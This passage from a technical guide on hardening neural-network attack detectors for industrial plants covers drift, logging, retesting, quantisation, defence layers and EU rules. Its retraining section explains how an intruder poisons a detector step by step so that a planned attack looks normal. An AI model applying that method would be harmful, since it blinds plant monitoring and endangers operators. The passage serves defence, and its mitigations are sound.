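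How much robustness a hardened network loses when a plant's operating conditions change is unknown. Pozdnyakov and colleagues, Mirzaei and colleagues and Heinrich and colleagues all tested their hardened networks on data from the same source as the training data. There is evidence that drift harms ordinary detection. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) cites a comparison of two recordings from one testbed, in which drift was large enough to make a detector trained on the older data useless. An easy way to measure the loss of robustness would be to train a hardened network in one operating mode of the Tennessee Eastman simulation and attack it in another.

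### What to log and when to test again

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025), written by the American cybersecurity agency with eight other agencies, advises operators to log the inputs and outputs of every AI component. For a hardened network, the log should hold the raw readings before scaling, the scaling constants, the alarm threshold, the version of the weights, the product being made and each sensor's last calibration. Engineers can then rerun an attack on recent data exactly as the network received it. Storage is not an obstacle, since at eight bytes a value, 52 readings every three minutes fill about 73 megabytes a year, and 51 readings a second fill about 13 gigabytes. Operators need to keep the log where an intruder with access to the historian can't rewrite it.

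Some events call for a new test at once:

| Event | What to check |
|---|---|
| Sensor replacement or recalibration | The new instrument's error against its budget, then PGD on records from that instrument |
| New input scaling | Every budget in physical units, then the full test sequence |
| New product or operating point | Clean and robust accuracy in the new conditions alone |
| New network connection | The threat model, especially signals with a budget of zero |
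| New weights, threshold or filter | The full test sequence, with an adaptive attack on the whole system |
| Three months without any of these | A quick PGD test on recent records |

Recent records rarely have confirmed labels, but the quick test doesn't need them. The engineer measures the share of records whose output PGD can change within the budget. If this share rises from 10% to 20%, with 400 well-separated records in each test, the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of these records are normal, so the test mainly measures how well the model resists forced false alarms. To test whether an attacker could hide a fault, the engineer can add the sensors' recent offsets to stored fault runs and attack the modified runs.

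CISA also recommends setting thresholds in advance for going back to a system without AI. A plant could, for example, return to fixed alarm limits when the share of changeable records doubles, and keep them until the cause is clear.

If a sensor has drifted, recalibrating it restores the lost margin and is much simpler than retraining. Retraining makes sense when the process has changed. The retraining has to include the attack loop, since fine-tuning on clean data alone does nothing to preserve robustness. The old fault runs should stay in the training data, because a few months of new operation may not contain any faults. Running the old and new networks side by side shows where their outputs differ before the new one takes over.

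### Retraining without learning the attack

Retraining on recent data gives an intruder a way to teach the detector that an attack is normal. Kravchik and colleagues assume that the intruder controls some sensors and knows the detector and its retraining schedule. The plant adds only records that raised no alarm to the training data. The intruder chooses a set of false records $D_p$ that will make a planned attack $Y^a$ look ordinary:

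$$\min_{D_p}\; L(Y^a, w^*), \qquad w^* = \arg\min_w L(D \cup D_p,\, w).$$

Here D is the genuine training data, L the detector's reconstruction error and w* the weights after retraining. The false records must stay below the alarm threshold, and so must genuine normal data after retraining. One of the researchers' two algorithms moves the false records step by step towards the planned attack. The other works backwards through the training updates to calculate how each false record changes the final weights. Both algorithms succeeded on artificial data and on data from a real control system.

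The alarm filter isn't enough. Suppose a simplified detector learns the average reported level of a tank, 500 mm, and raises an alarm when a reading differs from it by more than 20 mm. The intruder wants it to accept 700 mm. If the plant retrains the detector every week on only the latest week's data, the intruder can report 520 mm in the first week, 540 mm in the second, and so on. After nine retrainings the learned average is 680 mm, and a reading of 700 mm raises no alarm.

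Keeping some trusted records from commissioning in every training set limits this. If they make up a share a of the data and the alarm limit is τ, the average can never move further than

$$\frac{1-a}{a}\,\tau.$$

The limit is 20 mm when half the data is trusted, so the intruder never gets a reading above 540 mm accepted, but it rises to 180 mm when only a tenth is trusted, which is almost no protection. Neural detectors don't learn simple averages, so the formula is only a guide, but it shows that a very small sample of old data isn't enough. The detector also can't follow a large genuine change, so when one happens an engineer has to approve new trusted records, preferably after comparing them with laboratory samples or a manual reading.

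After retraining, engineers can check for the poisoning by forging each sensor's readings in turn, by several amounts, and confirming that the new detector still catches what the commissioned one caught. A check for false alarms will not reveal the poisoning, because the attack is designed to keep normal data below the threshold. The comparison has to be with the commissioned detector, because the small weekly changes would again pass a comparison with last week's.

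CISA names data poisoning as a threat but also advises operators to update models continuously with new plant data. Retraining an attack detector after a real change in the process, with someone's approval, is safer than retraining it automatically every week.

### Rechecking a low-precision copy

A network's weights and activations are often converted to 8-bit integers so that it can run on a camera or small controller. This changes the network slightly, so the robustness test has to be repeated on the converted version, and a certificate for the original doesn't cover it.

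*ARBiBench* tested an extreme case of reduced precision, image networks whose weights can each take only two values. These networks were less robust than full-precision ones on small datasets and more robust on large ones. Most plants have small datasets, which is a reason for caution, though 8-bit conversion changes a network far less.

Rounding the inputs can also enlarge an attack. If 256 levels cover a range of ±8σ, they lie 0.0625σ apart. An attack that uses the full training budget of 0.1σ can then cross two rounding boundaries and change the network's input by 0.125σ, a quarter more than the budget. Using finer input levels or training with a slightly larger budget avoids this.

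The recheck can follow three steps:

1. Run the stored clean and adversarial records through both networks and compare the labels.
2. Attack the converted network itself, with an approximate gradient for the rounding steps, and also with random search and with examples crafted on the full-precision original.
3. Repeat a sample of these tests on the device, with its own preprocessing.

If only the gradient attack becomes weaker after conversion, the likely explanation is gradient masking.

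### What the other layers cover

Most attacks on a plant's network have a simpler remedy than adversarial training, but each remedy leaves a gap.

| Layer | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated sensor links | Forged values on the way from the sensor, and replayed ones if messages carry a counter | A compromised sensor, or someone who heats a thermometer |
| Checks against physical balances | Forgeries that break a mass or energy balance by more than the tolerance | Smaller or coordinated forgeries, and processes without enough meters |
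| Redundant sensors | Single failures, and large forgeries of one instrument | An attacker who reaches all of them |
| Filtering | Brief or rapidly alternating changes | Slow ones |
| Hard interlocks | Operation beyond a physical limit, if their sensors are separate | Poor quality, hidden wear and needless shutdowns |
| An operator | Absurd estimates, and disagreements with what people can see or hear | Plausible errors, especially during many alarms |

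Kravchik and colleagues point out that redundant sensors protect against faults but not against targeted attacks, because they usually share the same location, protection and supplier. A second instrument of another make on a separate network would be harder for an attacker to reach. Operators can also be a useful layer of defence, but they need practice. CISA warns that people who rely on AI can lose the skill of running equipment without it, and suggests training them to check the AI's output against other instruments and their own senses.

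Adversarial training needs to cover the sensor changes that are too small for the plant's other checks to detect. If an alarm sounds when two pressure transmitters differ by more than 8 kPa, an attacker can shift one of them by several kilopascals unnoticed. A network trained with a budget of 8 kPa covers that gap. The tolerances of the existing checks are therefore a good basis for setting training budgets. Tightening a check allows a smaller budget, which reduces the loss of accuracy on clean data.

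Adversarial training also helps against false inputs that cryptographic checks cannot detect, such as when a supplier has altered the surface of a part. A signature on a purchased weather forecast proves who sent it but not that the wind speeds are right, and often no physical balance is available to check them.

Adversarial training does not protect against an intruder who replaces the model file or commands a valve directly. It also adds little protection against crude forgeries that simpler checks already catch.

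### When defences conflict

Adding one defence can weaken another. HAT's collapse under random noise suggests that it may combine poorly with randomised smoothing, which adds such noise to every input. Li and colleagues saw a milder collapse in networks that combined adversarial training with some advanced forms of data augmentation, even though augmentation usually makes networks more tolerant.

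Adversarial training against forced false alarms can make poisoning easier. If it widens the tank detector's tolerance from 20 to 30 mm, the intruder can poison the detector in six retrainings instead of nine.

Filtering only some of the signals can cause false alarms in a physical check. Suppose a plant averages a tank's level over 60 seconds but does not average the flow readings. When a pump starts to add 6 m³/h to a tank with an area of 2 m², the true level rises by 50 mm in the first minute, but the averaged level rises by only 25 mm. A mass-balance alarm with a tolerance of 10 mm then sounds at every pump start, and somebody will eventually widen the tolerance, which gives an attacker more room. Filtering all the signals in the same way prevents this. The last two cases are calculations, not measurements, but engineers can easily test for them by attacking the complete system and counting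 its false alarms each time they add a layer.

### What rules and guidance require

None of the main rules and guidance documents requires adversarial training. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closest. It requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and keep it throughout their life. Their protection must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples and data poisoning. Adversarial training, a tamper detector and a fail-safe plan are all possible measures. Providers must declare accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't require them to publish robust accuracy or an attack budget. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues find shortcomings in these provisions and want to bring their terms closer to those of machine-learning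 research.

The obligations do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products. The listed uses include critical infrastructure, according to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley. Systems already in use before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. The amended provision doesn't specify whether adversarial retraining counts as a significant design change, so a plant should ask before it retrains.

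Article 15 will not apply to many plant networks. Under the amended definition, a safety component either has a safety function or endangers people or property when it fails. A camera that only sorts scratched covers from good ones probably meets neither condition.

The same amendment took machinery out of the Act's direct scope. The Commission must instead add matching requirements for AI safety components in machines to the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The regulation becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to Phoenix Contact's *Safety meets Cybersecurity*. The regulation's section on protection against corruption requires that no connected or remote device can cause a dangerous situation, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions. The standard EN 50742 offers a way to comply. These duties protect the machine's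 control functions, and a manufacturer can meet them without hardening a neural network. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, no harmonised standards for AI exist under the regulation yet, but its essential safety requirements apply regardless.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks, NIST AI 100-2, is voluntary. IEC 62443, the main series of security standards for industrial control systems, covers matters such as network zones, access control and message integrity, but sets no target for robust accuracy. In its guidance, which is also voluntary, CISA asks operators to add adversarial inputs to their threat models and to attack their own AI systems regularly, but leaves the choice of defence to them.
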